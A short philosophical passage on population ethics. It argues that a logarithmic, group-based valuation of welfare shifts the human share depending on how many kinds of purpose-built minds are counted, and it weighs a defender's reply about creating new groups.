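The result also depends on how minds are divided into groups. If purpose-built minds came in ten distinct kinds, the logarithmic version would cut the human share from a half to an eleventh. A defender could say that creating a new group does not in itself make the world better, so there is no reason to create more of them. But that principle also implies that adding purpose-built minds to a world with only humans would make it neither better nor worse, however happy those minds would be.
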